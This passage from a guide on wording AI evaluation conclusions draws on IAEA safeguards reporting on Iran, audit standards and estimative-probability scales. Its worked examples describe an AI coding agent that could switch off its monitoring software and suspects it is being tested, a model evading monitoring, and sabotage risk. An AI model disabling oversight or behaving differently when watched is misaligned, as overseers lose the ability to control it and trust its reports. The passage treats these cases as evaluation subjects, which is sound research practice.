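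The last row contains states with little or no nuclear material. The original text of their protocol suspended their duty to send the IAEA an initial report on all their nuclear material and the inspectors' right to verify it. The JAEA table lists 14 such states for 2024 and none for 2023, because the IAEA had only just stopped drawing conclusions for them. A state could lose its conclusion without doing anything wrong, because the IAEA had decided that it could no longer support what it had been publishing about these states.

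The form of the conclusion does not depend on who is to blame for missing evidence. War has prevented inspectors from verifying some of the material Ukraine declared. The EU statement attributes this to conditions outside Ukraine's control and notes that inspectors found no sign of a proliferation concern, but the agency still withheld the stronger conclusion for 2025.

An AI developer's list of its models resembles a state's declaration. An evaluator that tests every model on the list can draw a conclusion about the declared models, but it needs some way of looking for undeclared ones before it can draw a conclusion about all the developer's models.

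### How the inspectors write about Iran

The agency's reports on Iran show how its wording changes when it loses access. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. Further attacks began in February 2026. As of IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, inspectors had recently returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant but had not visited any of Iran's other declared facilities during the reporting period.

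The report still gives a figure for Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg as of 13 June 2025. According to the report, the estimate of Iran's stockpile is based on information from Iran, earlier inspections and the facilities' past operating records. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the total, according to a footnote. Readers can therefore tell that the other 8 kg was only ever an estimate and that the whole figure was a year old.

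The agency writes that it "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stockpile. It did not write that the stockpile was "believed to be" about 440 kg, although many people believed this. In June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, spoke of a "widespread impression" that the material had stayed where it was (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*), but he kept that impression out of the agency's formal conclusion.

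The report states when inspectors learned something remotely. Inspectors "observed, through the analysis of commercially-available satellite imagery," regular traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. They did not infer that anyone was moving the uranium, and asked Iran to let them check. The report is similarly careful with Iran's own statements. It quotes Iran's phrase that an enrichment plant at Isfahan had been "subjected to" attack, and adds that the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is and can't verify its status.

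Each gap limits only the conclusions that depend on it. In February 2021, inspectors lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so the report gives no current number of centrifuges. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol the same month, so the agency offers no credible assurance that undeclared material is absent. The report lists Bushehr, which inspectors visited from 1 to 3 June, as the only exception to the lack of access.

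The conclusions weakened further over time. IAEA (2026) had warned in February that the longer the agency went without verifying Iran's declared material, the greater the risk that it could give no assurance about it. By 13 November, it could not give that assurance. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, in The Business Times, quotes the agency's latest report: "The agency is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion".

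In an auditor's terms, this is a disclaimer. The agency did not accuse Iran of diverting material, which would have been an adverse opinion. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), from the Iranian news outlet Tabnak, points this out. The difference matters because military action has twice followed the agency's findings on Iran, according to The Business Times.

An evaluator can disclaim a conclusion on one question and still make an adverse finding on another. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The board had evidence of those failures regardless of what had happened to the uranium. The agency can also express concern about a site without claiming to know what is happening there. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment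 plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency is "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant, which Iran has declared but never let it inspect.

### Four proposed levels for AI

Brundage and colleagues have proposed a comparable scale for companies that develop frontier models. Each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) combines a depth of access with a degree of trust in the company. The dates are their estimates from January 2026.

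| Level | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, used much as a customer's software would use them, plus some written reasoning and internal information | Most of what the company states | Already, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to the main systems, samples of logs, safety documents, staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
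| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and the right to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Very little, though an unknown method of evasion could still succeed | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

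They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Very roughly, they expect an audit to cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million a year above that. Some of them work for organisations that would do such audits, including METR and Apollo Research.

The two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are much less likely to catch fraud. At AAL-1 the auditor might report that it found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is the negative form of limited assurance. At AAL-2 it might report that it repeated the company's own tests and confirm that the company followed its release procedure. At AAL-3 it might confirm that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

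These examples concern a system, a procedure and a whole company, so the levels differ in what they cover as well as in how much confidence they express. Brundage and colleagues want audits to move towards covering the whole company because of what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company's risk. One kind is "portfolio blindness", where the auditor examines a well-behaved public product while a riskier system runs elsewhere in the company. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates this because HPIM was an internal research model, which an auditor that had tested only the models OpenAI sold would have missed.

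Combining breadth and depth in one number loses information. Suppose one team studies the inner workings of a single model for three weeks, and another interviews staff for six months without running a model. Neither evaluation fits a level well, and a reader who saw only "AAL-1" or "AAL-2" would learn little about either. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic had much in common with AAL-2, but METR was measuring the speed of research, not auditing the company's safety. A level is useful as a short label beside a description of the work, which is how auditors use "limited assurance".

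Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without good reason. They cite ISA 705 and AS 3105 as established practice, but those standards permit less. If managers deny access, an auditor may qualify the opinion, disclaim it or withdraw, but needs evidence of misstatement to issue an adverse opinion. An evaluator may well become more suspicious after a refusal, and can report the refusal and its concern, as the nuclear agency does, but it should not publish the suspicion as a finding that the company's claim is false.

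### Objections to borrowing these forms

Auditors judge accounts against accounting rules set before the audit begins, but few such rules exist for AI. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) argues that AI auditors should build on ISAE 3000 instead of inventing their own profession. He has an interest in this conclusion because he writes for BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, but he is frank about what is missing.

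Brown's main evidence is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission modelled these audits on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance. According to Brown, the auditors handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk, but struggled to judge how its algorithms behaved. There were hardly any criteria for this, so each firm had to develop its own, and two firms could follow the same standard and reach opposite opinions on the same algorithm.

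A developer's own safety thresholds can fill part of the gap, since they are at least written down. But ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be neutral, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons changed between its reports. An evaluator that uses a developer's threshold should therefore quote it, give its date, and state that the developer wrote it.

Brown also points out that AI systems are stochastic, so the same input can produce different outputs. An evaluator that repeats a test may get a different result, whereas an auditor who rereads a balance sheet finds the same figures. Nobody has settled how many runs are enough. Even when the 3/*n* rule excludes a failure rate above 1%, the evaluator still has to judge whether 1% is material.

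Financial accounts cover a year that has ended, whereas a developer can change an AI system the day after the test by connecting a new tool or loosening a filter. Brundage and colleagues think some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. This rule is sensible for AI whichever level the evaluator uses, but it depends on the developer disclosing the change unless the evaluator can monitor the system directly.

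Companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason not to upset them, and a commercial AI auditor would be in the same position. Brundage and colleagues would allow this arrangement at the lower levels, with disclosure of financial ties at AAL-1 and stricter rules at AAL-2, such as a waiting period before people move between auditor and company. From AAL-3, the auditor's funding would have to come from elsewhere. Fixed forms of conclusion help a little, because a client can gradually get an evaluator to soften freely worded caveats, but any reader can see whether an opinion contains the words "except for".

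The forms also work better in finance because a listed company needs an audit report, so a disclaimer pressures its managers to give the auditor access to records. A developer that receives a disclaimer from an AI evaluator can usually release its model anyway. Until a regulator, an insurer or a large customer insists on a conclusion, a disclaimer will mainly affect readers. That effect is still useful, and an evaluator can decline to conclude before anyone has agreed on what "safe" means.

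### One assessment at three levels of access

Suppose a developer claims that none of its models can break into more than 5% of a set of practice networks without human help. The developer and an outside evaluator agree on the networks in advance, so the claim has a clear criterion.

At first the developer offers three weeks' use of the model that it is about to sell. The evaluator tries 60 different networks once each, and the model breaks into none. If the networks are a fair sample of the set, this rules out a rate above about 5% at 95% confidence, but only for the evaluator's own tools and budget. The developer's engineers might get more out of the model. The evaluator may write:

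"In 60 attempts over three weeks, we found nothing to make us believe that the version of 1 October exceeds the 5% limit. We rely on the developer's statement that customers will receive this version. We express no conclusion on the developer's other models."

The developer's claim was about all its models, so on that claim the evaluator has disclaimed.

The developer then agrees to two months of access to all 12 models on its internal list, with their safeguards off. The evaluator may fine-tune them, read the developer's own test logs and interview its engineers about the best tools. It also confirms that the version on sale matches the one it tested. The most successful model breaks into 3 of 300 networks, or 1%, well below the limit. The conclusion can now take the positive form:

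"In our opinion, none of the 12 models that the developer declared to us on 1 October exceeds the 5% limit."

If the developer had withheld one of the 12 models, the right form of conclusion would depend on which one. If it were an old, small model, the evaluator could write "except for any higher rate that we might have found in the model we could not test". If it were the newest and most capable model, the whole claim would depend on it, and the evaluator should again disclaim a conclusion, however well the other 11 had done.

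Finally, the developer opens its computing records and lets the evaluator visit its data centres. In the past year its chips could have done 100 units of work, and the declared models account for 97. Training the model that broke into three networks took 10 units. The missing 3 units are too few for a secret model of that size, unless the developer has found a way to train one with less than a third of the computing power. The evaluator may now drop the word "declared":

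"In our opinion, no model that the developer trained in the past year on the hardware we inspected exceeds the 5% limit."

This still leaves out a model that the developer trained on rented chips or obtained from someone else. It also describes access close to AAL-3, which no evaluator could obtain when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

An evaluator needs much less access to reach an adverse conclusion than a favorable one. If the model had broken into 20 of the 60 networks in the first three weeks, the evaluator could have issued an adverse conclusion at once, because a single model over the limit refutes the claim that all of them are within it. A developer that restricts access may keep the evaluator from seeing its worst model, but any failure the evaluator has already seen is still evidence.

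Suppose the developer ends the arrangement on 10 January and keeps training new models. The evaluator's October conclusion remains true of October. Its next report should repeat the conclusion with its date, and add that the evaluator has had no access since 10 January and cannot provide any information on the models the developer has trained since then.

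## Wording likelihood, confidence and limits

An evaluator that has chosen the right form of conclusion still has to put into words how probable the conclusion is and how good the evidence is. Readers can understand those words quite differently from how the evaluator meant them, and usually neither side finds out.

### "A serious possibility"

In the 1950s Sherman Kent sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the drafting of the American government's main intelligence assessments. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls an assessment from March 1951 which stated that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent replied that he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the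 official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

Kent then asked the other members of the board. Each had a different figure in mind, from about 20% to 80%, although they had all worked on the sentence and approved it. Committees often keep vague phrases because people who disagree can all sign them. A team of evaluators can find out whether it agrees by having each member write down a number before anyone proposes a wording. If the numbers range from 20% to 80%, the team should report that it disagreed.

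Not every sentence needs a probability. Kent describes an officer presenting aerial photographs of a new airfield. The officer states as fact that the runway is 10,000 feet long, because the camera recorded it. He says the airfield is "almost certainly" military, because every aircraft on it is. It is harder to judge whether the owners will lengthen the runway, since they may not have decided yet. An AI evaluator needs no probability word when reporting a model's score, but does need one when predicting whether the developer will loosen its safeguards next year.

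### Tying words to numbers

Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to fix the meaning of such words. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but abandoned this because their evidence could not support distinctions that fine. Their second attempt had five grades: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%), each with a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points. They reserved "possible" for important events to which nobody could attach odds, and ruled that it must never take an adjective such as "serious".

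Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that this gave language a false precision and that a phrase like "may well" was useful. Kent answered that the phrase suggested odds without committing the writer to any. He conceded that many readers were poets too and would miss a careful writer's exact meaning. He gave up on printing the table in every estimate.

ODNI's Directive 203 now requires American intelligence analysts who express a likelihood to use one of two sets of terms:

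| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The directive strongly discourages mixing the two sets of terms, and an analyst who does so must add a note that they mean the same thing. ODNI's list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included the directive in April 2026. In July, the Federation of American Scientists' list of the same name showed no replacement.

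Analysts do not always use a probability scale when the rules require it. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments claims that only a tiny percentage used the scale. The analyst wants four categories instead of seven, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. But an analyst who thinks the chance is around 70% doesn't need that precision to choose "likely". The difficulty arises near the boundaries between categories, and a four-category scale would still have some, though fewer.

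British intelligence analysts use a similar "probability yardstick". In the version that Defence Intelligence explained publicly in 2023, "unlikely" means 25–35%, a much narrower range than the American 20–45%, and "realistic possibility" means 40% to just under 50%. An evaluator who writes for readers in both countries should name the scale or, better, print the numbers.

These scales are of little use for rare catastrophes. The American one starts at 1%, and its lowest band doesn't distinguish 1% from 5%, a difference that would matter to most people if the event were a disaster. Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 "very low but not negligible", a phrase that appears on neither scale. One reader might take it to mean 1 in 50 and another 1 in 50,000, so both could agree with the report but disagree about whether to release the model. An evaluator should give its own figure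 for such a risk, even if only an upper limit, or say that it can't support one.

"Unlikely" causes a related problem. Kent noticed that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that calling it "improbable" makes it sound like a reason to relax. For a dangerous capability, "about a 30% chance that the model can do this" is better than "the model is unlikely to be able to do this", though both describe the same judgment.

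### Whether readers recover the intended odds

Readers who don't read the definitions have to rely on their own sense of the words. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's article, Wark reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

Later experiments compared readers' answers with official definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested how people in 24 countries understood sentences from its reports. Readers gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their answers were closer to the official meaning when the sentences included the numerical range beside the word.

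Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested Directive 203's scale in an online experiment with 924 people. One group saw the range in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A second could click to open the full table, a third could hover over a term to see its range, and a control group saw no numbers. Only the brackets helped substantially, with 66% of answers matching the directive's meaning on average, compared with 32% in the control group.

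A glossary at the back of a report does little good, so evaluators should put the numerical range in brackets every time they use a probability word. They should still expect some readers to misunderstand the word.

### Keeping likelihood and confidence apart

Likelihood is how probable a claim is, and confidence is how good the evidence behind that judgment is. Suppose one evaluator sees a model succeed in 30 of 300 attempts at a task and another sees it succeed in 1 of 10. Both estimate the success rate at 10%. Each then runs ten more attempts and sees five successes. The first evaluator's total is now 35 out of 310, or 11%, while the second's is 6 out of 20, or 30%. The first evaluator's original estimate deserved much more confidence because it was based on enough attempts that ten more barely changed it.

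Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Consider "We have low confidence that the model is likely to evade monitoring." Some readers will conclude that the model probably can't evade monitoring, when the writer meant that it probably can but that the evidence is thin. Two sentences avoid this:

"The model is likely (55–80%) to be able to evade monitoring. We have low confidence in this judgment because we ran only ten attempts and the developer chose the tasks."

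When an evaluator reports low confidence, the reason it gives matters more than the word "low". The directive lists what confidence can rest on, including the logic of the argument and the quantity and quality of the sources, but it doesn't define separate levels, so two evaluators could use "moderate" for very different evidence.

Statisticians use "confidence" in a narrower sense, which can mislead readers of reports that use the word both ways. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for similar questions runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better. Like the intervals around METR's time horizons, this one reflects only the uncertainty that comes from the limited number of questions. An evaluator can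 therefore report a narrow interval and still have low confidence in its conclusion, for instance because the questions were about the wrong subject.

ODNI also expects analysts to state how a major judgment differs from what they published before and whether new information or different reasoning led to the change. The same practice would help readers of evaluations that appear with each new model. A change from "unlikely" in June to "likely" in November could mean that the model improved, that the evaluator used better tools, or that a different person wrote the summary.

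### What a statement of limits should contain

Many reports contain a sentence like this:

"Our evaluation was subject to constraints of time and access, and its results may not generalise to other settings."

The sentence is true of every evaluation, so it tells readers nothing about this one. A useful statement of limits explains what the evaluator did not examine, why, which conclusion this affects, in which direction, and what would settle the question:

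"We gave the model at most 10 million tokens per attack because we could not afford more. Its 4% success rate may therefore be too low, which weakens our conclusion that it poses little threat to small companies' networks. Repeating the 50 attacks with 100 million tokens each would show how much the token limit affects the success rate."

Of the details about a limit, evaluators most often leave out the direction of its effect, although readers can't use the limit without it. If a report mentions both a small token budget and possible contamination but doesn't say that the first lowers a score and the second raises it, readers may assume that the two errors cancel out. An evaluator that doesn't know the direction should say so.

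The reason for a limit also affects how readers respond. If the evaluator ran out of money, a funder can fix the problem. If the developer declined a request, readers may want to ask the developer why.

Readers can miss an important limit in a long list as easily as in boilerplate. If a report lists twenty limits in no particular order, few readers will notice that the fourteenth could reverse the conclusion. A limit that important belongs beside the conclusion it affects, and minor ones can go in an appendix.

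### What the reporting checklists ask for

Several groups have proposed lists of what an evaluation report should contain. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the longest, based on 25 earlier works and interviews with ten experts. The Canadian guide proposes a shorter minimum. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the UK and the EU, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. It covers only automated tests, in which software grades the answers. It leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results, so it is mainly a guide to producing sound scores.

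| What to report | Staufer and colleagues | ISED | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | Goal, components tested and exclusions | Purpose and the kind of use the results apply to | Precise definition of what the test measures, and exclusions |
| Model and settings | Version, tools and supporting software | Version, settings and prompts | Version, provider, settings and whether safeguards were on |
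| Uncertainty | How to interpret scores | Confidence intervals in almost all evaluations | Standard errors or intervals |
| Assumptions | A principle for the whole report | No separate item | No separate item |
| Access and time | Level of access, documents, restrictions, computing power and time | No separate item | No separate item |
| Ties to the developer | Selection, payment, contracts and conflicts of interest | Relationship with the developer | No separate item |
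| When the result expires | Changes that would make it obsolete | No separate item | No separate item |

The Canadian guide covers what to withhold in the most detail. It advises evaluators not to publish working attack methods or all of their test questions, but allows them to explain how they created and checked a secret dataset. It also suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer.

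None of the three lists has an item for whether a statement is the evaluator's own observation or something the developer said. An evaluator could complete all three and still present a developer's attestation as its own finding.

Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, some written by developers and some by outsiders. Each report received 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine elements, depending on how fully it covered that element. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report could earn full marks by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. The average score was 0.86.

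The reports were strongest on limitations and test scope. Eighteen discussed limitations, ten of them only minimally. Twelve mentioned assumptions, and seven specified the evaluators' access or resources. Only three disclosed anything about how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and these disclosures mostly concerned people hired to provide a human comparison. No report stated what would make its findings obsolete.

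Seven of the 20 reports came from METR, Apollo Research or government institutes. Their published scores averaged about 1.0, compared with 0.8 for the developers' reports. But all seven scored zero on selection, payment and conflicts of interest, the element that matters most to an outside evaluator's credibility. The scoring is coarse, the sample is small, and practice has changed since. For example, METR's 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack disclosed its terms and what it had accepted from OpenAI.

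The international network recommends what it calls preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve the planned experiments and a draft report before they start testing the model. This would improve the report's wording as well as the tests. An evaluator could write two versions of its main conclusion in advance, one for a good result and one for a bad result, with blanks for the numbers. It would then be harder to soften the wording after seeing the results to spare someone embarrassment.

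### Rewriting an overreaching paragraph

Suppose an evaluator has tested an AI coding agent called Heron, whose developer uses monitoring software to record what it does. The evaluator gave Heron 300 different tasks in which it could have switched the software off, and it never did. The developer added that it had found no such case in two months of use by its own staff. The first draft reads:

"Our independent evaluation confirms that Heron does not switch off its monitoring. It never did so in testing or in two months of internal use. Companies can safely let it work unsupervised."

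The evaluator first attributes each claim to its source:

"In 300 test runs, we never saw Heron switch off its monitoring. The developer told us that it had found no such case in two months of internal use, but we have not seen its logs."

The claim about unsupervised work is removed because it has no source. The evaluator studied only one kind of misbehaviour, so Heron might still misbehave in other ways, such as deleting a customer's files.

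The evaluator next adds the dates. The tests ran from 2 to 13 November 2026, and the developer's statement covers September and October. To name the version, the evaluator has to ask which one the staff were using, and learns that it was Heron 2.0. The tests used Heron 2.1, so the two pieces of evidence concern different models, although they seemed to confirm each other in the first draft.

Readers mainly want to know what will happen when customers use Heron, which nobody has observed. The evaluator can answer only conditionally. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 clean runs give an upper limit of about 1%:

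"If customers receive version 2.1 and it behaves in their work as it did in our tests, it should switch off its monitoring in fewer than about 1 in 100 comparable tasks."

The second condition is doubtful, because in 60 of the 300 runs Heron wrote that it might be in a test. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that Heron behaves the same way in real use. If it had no strong view before the tests, it can treat the 95% behind the 1% limit as roughly a probability. The chance that the true rate in use is below 1% is then at least 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%, which is "very likely" on Directive 203's scale. The evaluator can now replace the doubtful condition with a likelihood, and add its confidence and the main limit:

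"From 2 to 13 November 2026, we tested Heron 2.1 on 300 different tasks in which it could have switched off its monitoring, and it never did. The developer has told us that customers will receive this version. If they do, we judge it very likely (80–95%) that Heron will switch off its monitoring in fewer than 1 in 100 comparable tasks."

"We have moderate confidence in this judgment. We designed and ran the tests ourselves, but in 60 runs the model wrote that it might be in a test. We could not observe real use, because version 2.1 had not been released. If Heron behaves worse when it does not suspect a test, the true rate is higher than the one we measured. Logs from the first month of real use would help settle this."

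"The developer also told us it had found no such case in two months of using version 2.0. We have not seen the logs and give the statement little weight. We did not test whether Heron is safe to leave unsupervised."

### A summary that others can quote

Few people will quote three paragraphs. Some of the experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers are short of time and often read evaluation reports only at a high level. The evaluator should therefore write the sentence it wants them to repeat:

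"Heron 2.1 never switched off its monitoring in 300 test runs in November 2026. We judge it very likely (80–95%) that it will switch off its monitoring in fewer than 1 in 100 comparable tasks in real use."

A journalist who quotes this sentence only up to the second comma still makes a true statement about 300 test runs. If the evaluator had written "Heron does not switch off its monitoring, although our tests had limitations," quoting only the words before "although" would bring back the claim that the evaluator had carefully removed.

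Kent's colleagues once had to produce tables showing how a foreign country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. They worried that someone would separate the tables from the warnings in the text, so they printed across each table in red that nobody should use the figures without those warnings. An evaluator can similarly put the model's version, the date and the main limit inside a chart image, so that they remain when someone copies it.

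### Hedging until nothing is left

An evaluator that worries about overclaiming may go too far the other way:

"It cannot be excluded that Heron might, under certain circumstances, potentially interfere with its monitoring, and further research may be needed."

Nobody could prove this sentence wrong, and the evaluator could have written it before running any tests, so readers learn nothing from it about what happened in the 300 runs.

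Stacked hedges also make a claim's likelihood unclear, so one probability word per claim is enough. Kent points out that if "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it is likely" should mean 75% of 75%, or about 56%. Almost no writer intends this, but a reader can't tell whether the extra words express modesty or further doubt. He also complains that writers use "seems" and "suggests" without saying to whom something seems so or why.

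"We cannot rule out" is the most common hedge of this kind. It applies even to very unlikely outcomes. Kent imagines a race that any of ten horses could win, including the one with three legs. If an evaluator writes that they "cannot rule out" that a model could help to build a biological weapon, readers don't know whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or better than even.

The phrase "cannot rule out" can have consequences when a safety policy requires extra protection unless the developer can rule out a dangerous ability. Even then, the people choosing the protection need to know how probable the danger is. If the evaluator has an estimate, it should state it, for example "we think there is about a 5% chance". If it looked but has no basis for any odds, it should use Kent's unmodified "possible" and explain why it can't give an estimate. If it never looked, it should write "we did not test this".

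Kent warned that readers stop paying attention when a report contains too many "possibles" of little consequence. For each hedged sentence, an evaluator can ask what would make it false. If nothing would, the evaluator should add a number or cut the sentence. Numbers also let readers check the evaluator's record later. If an evaluator called 20 claims "likely (55–80%)", roughly 11 to 16 should prove true. If all 20 do, the evaluator was too cautious.
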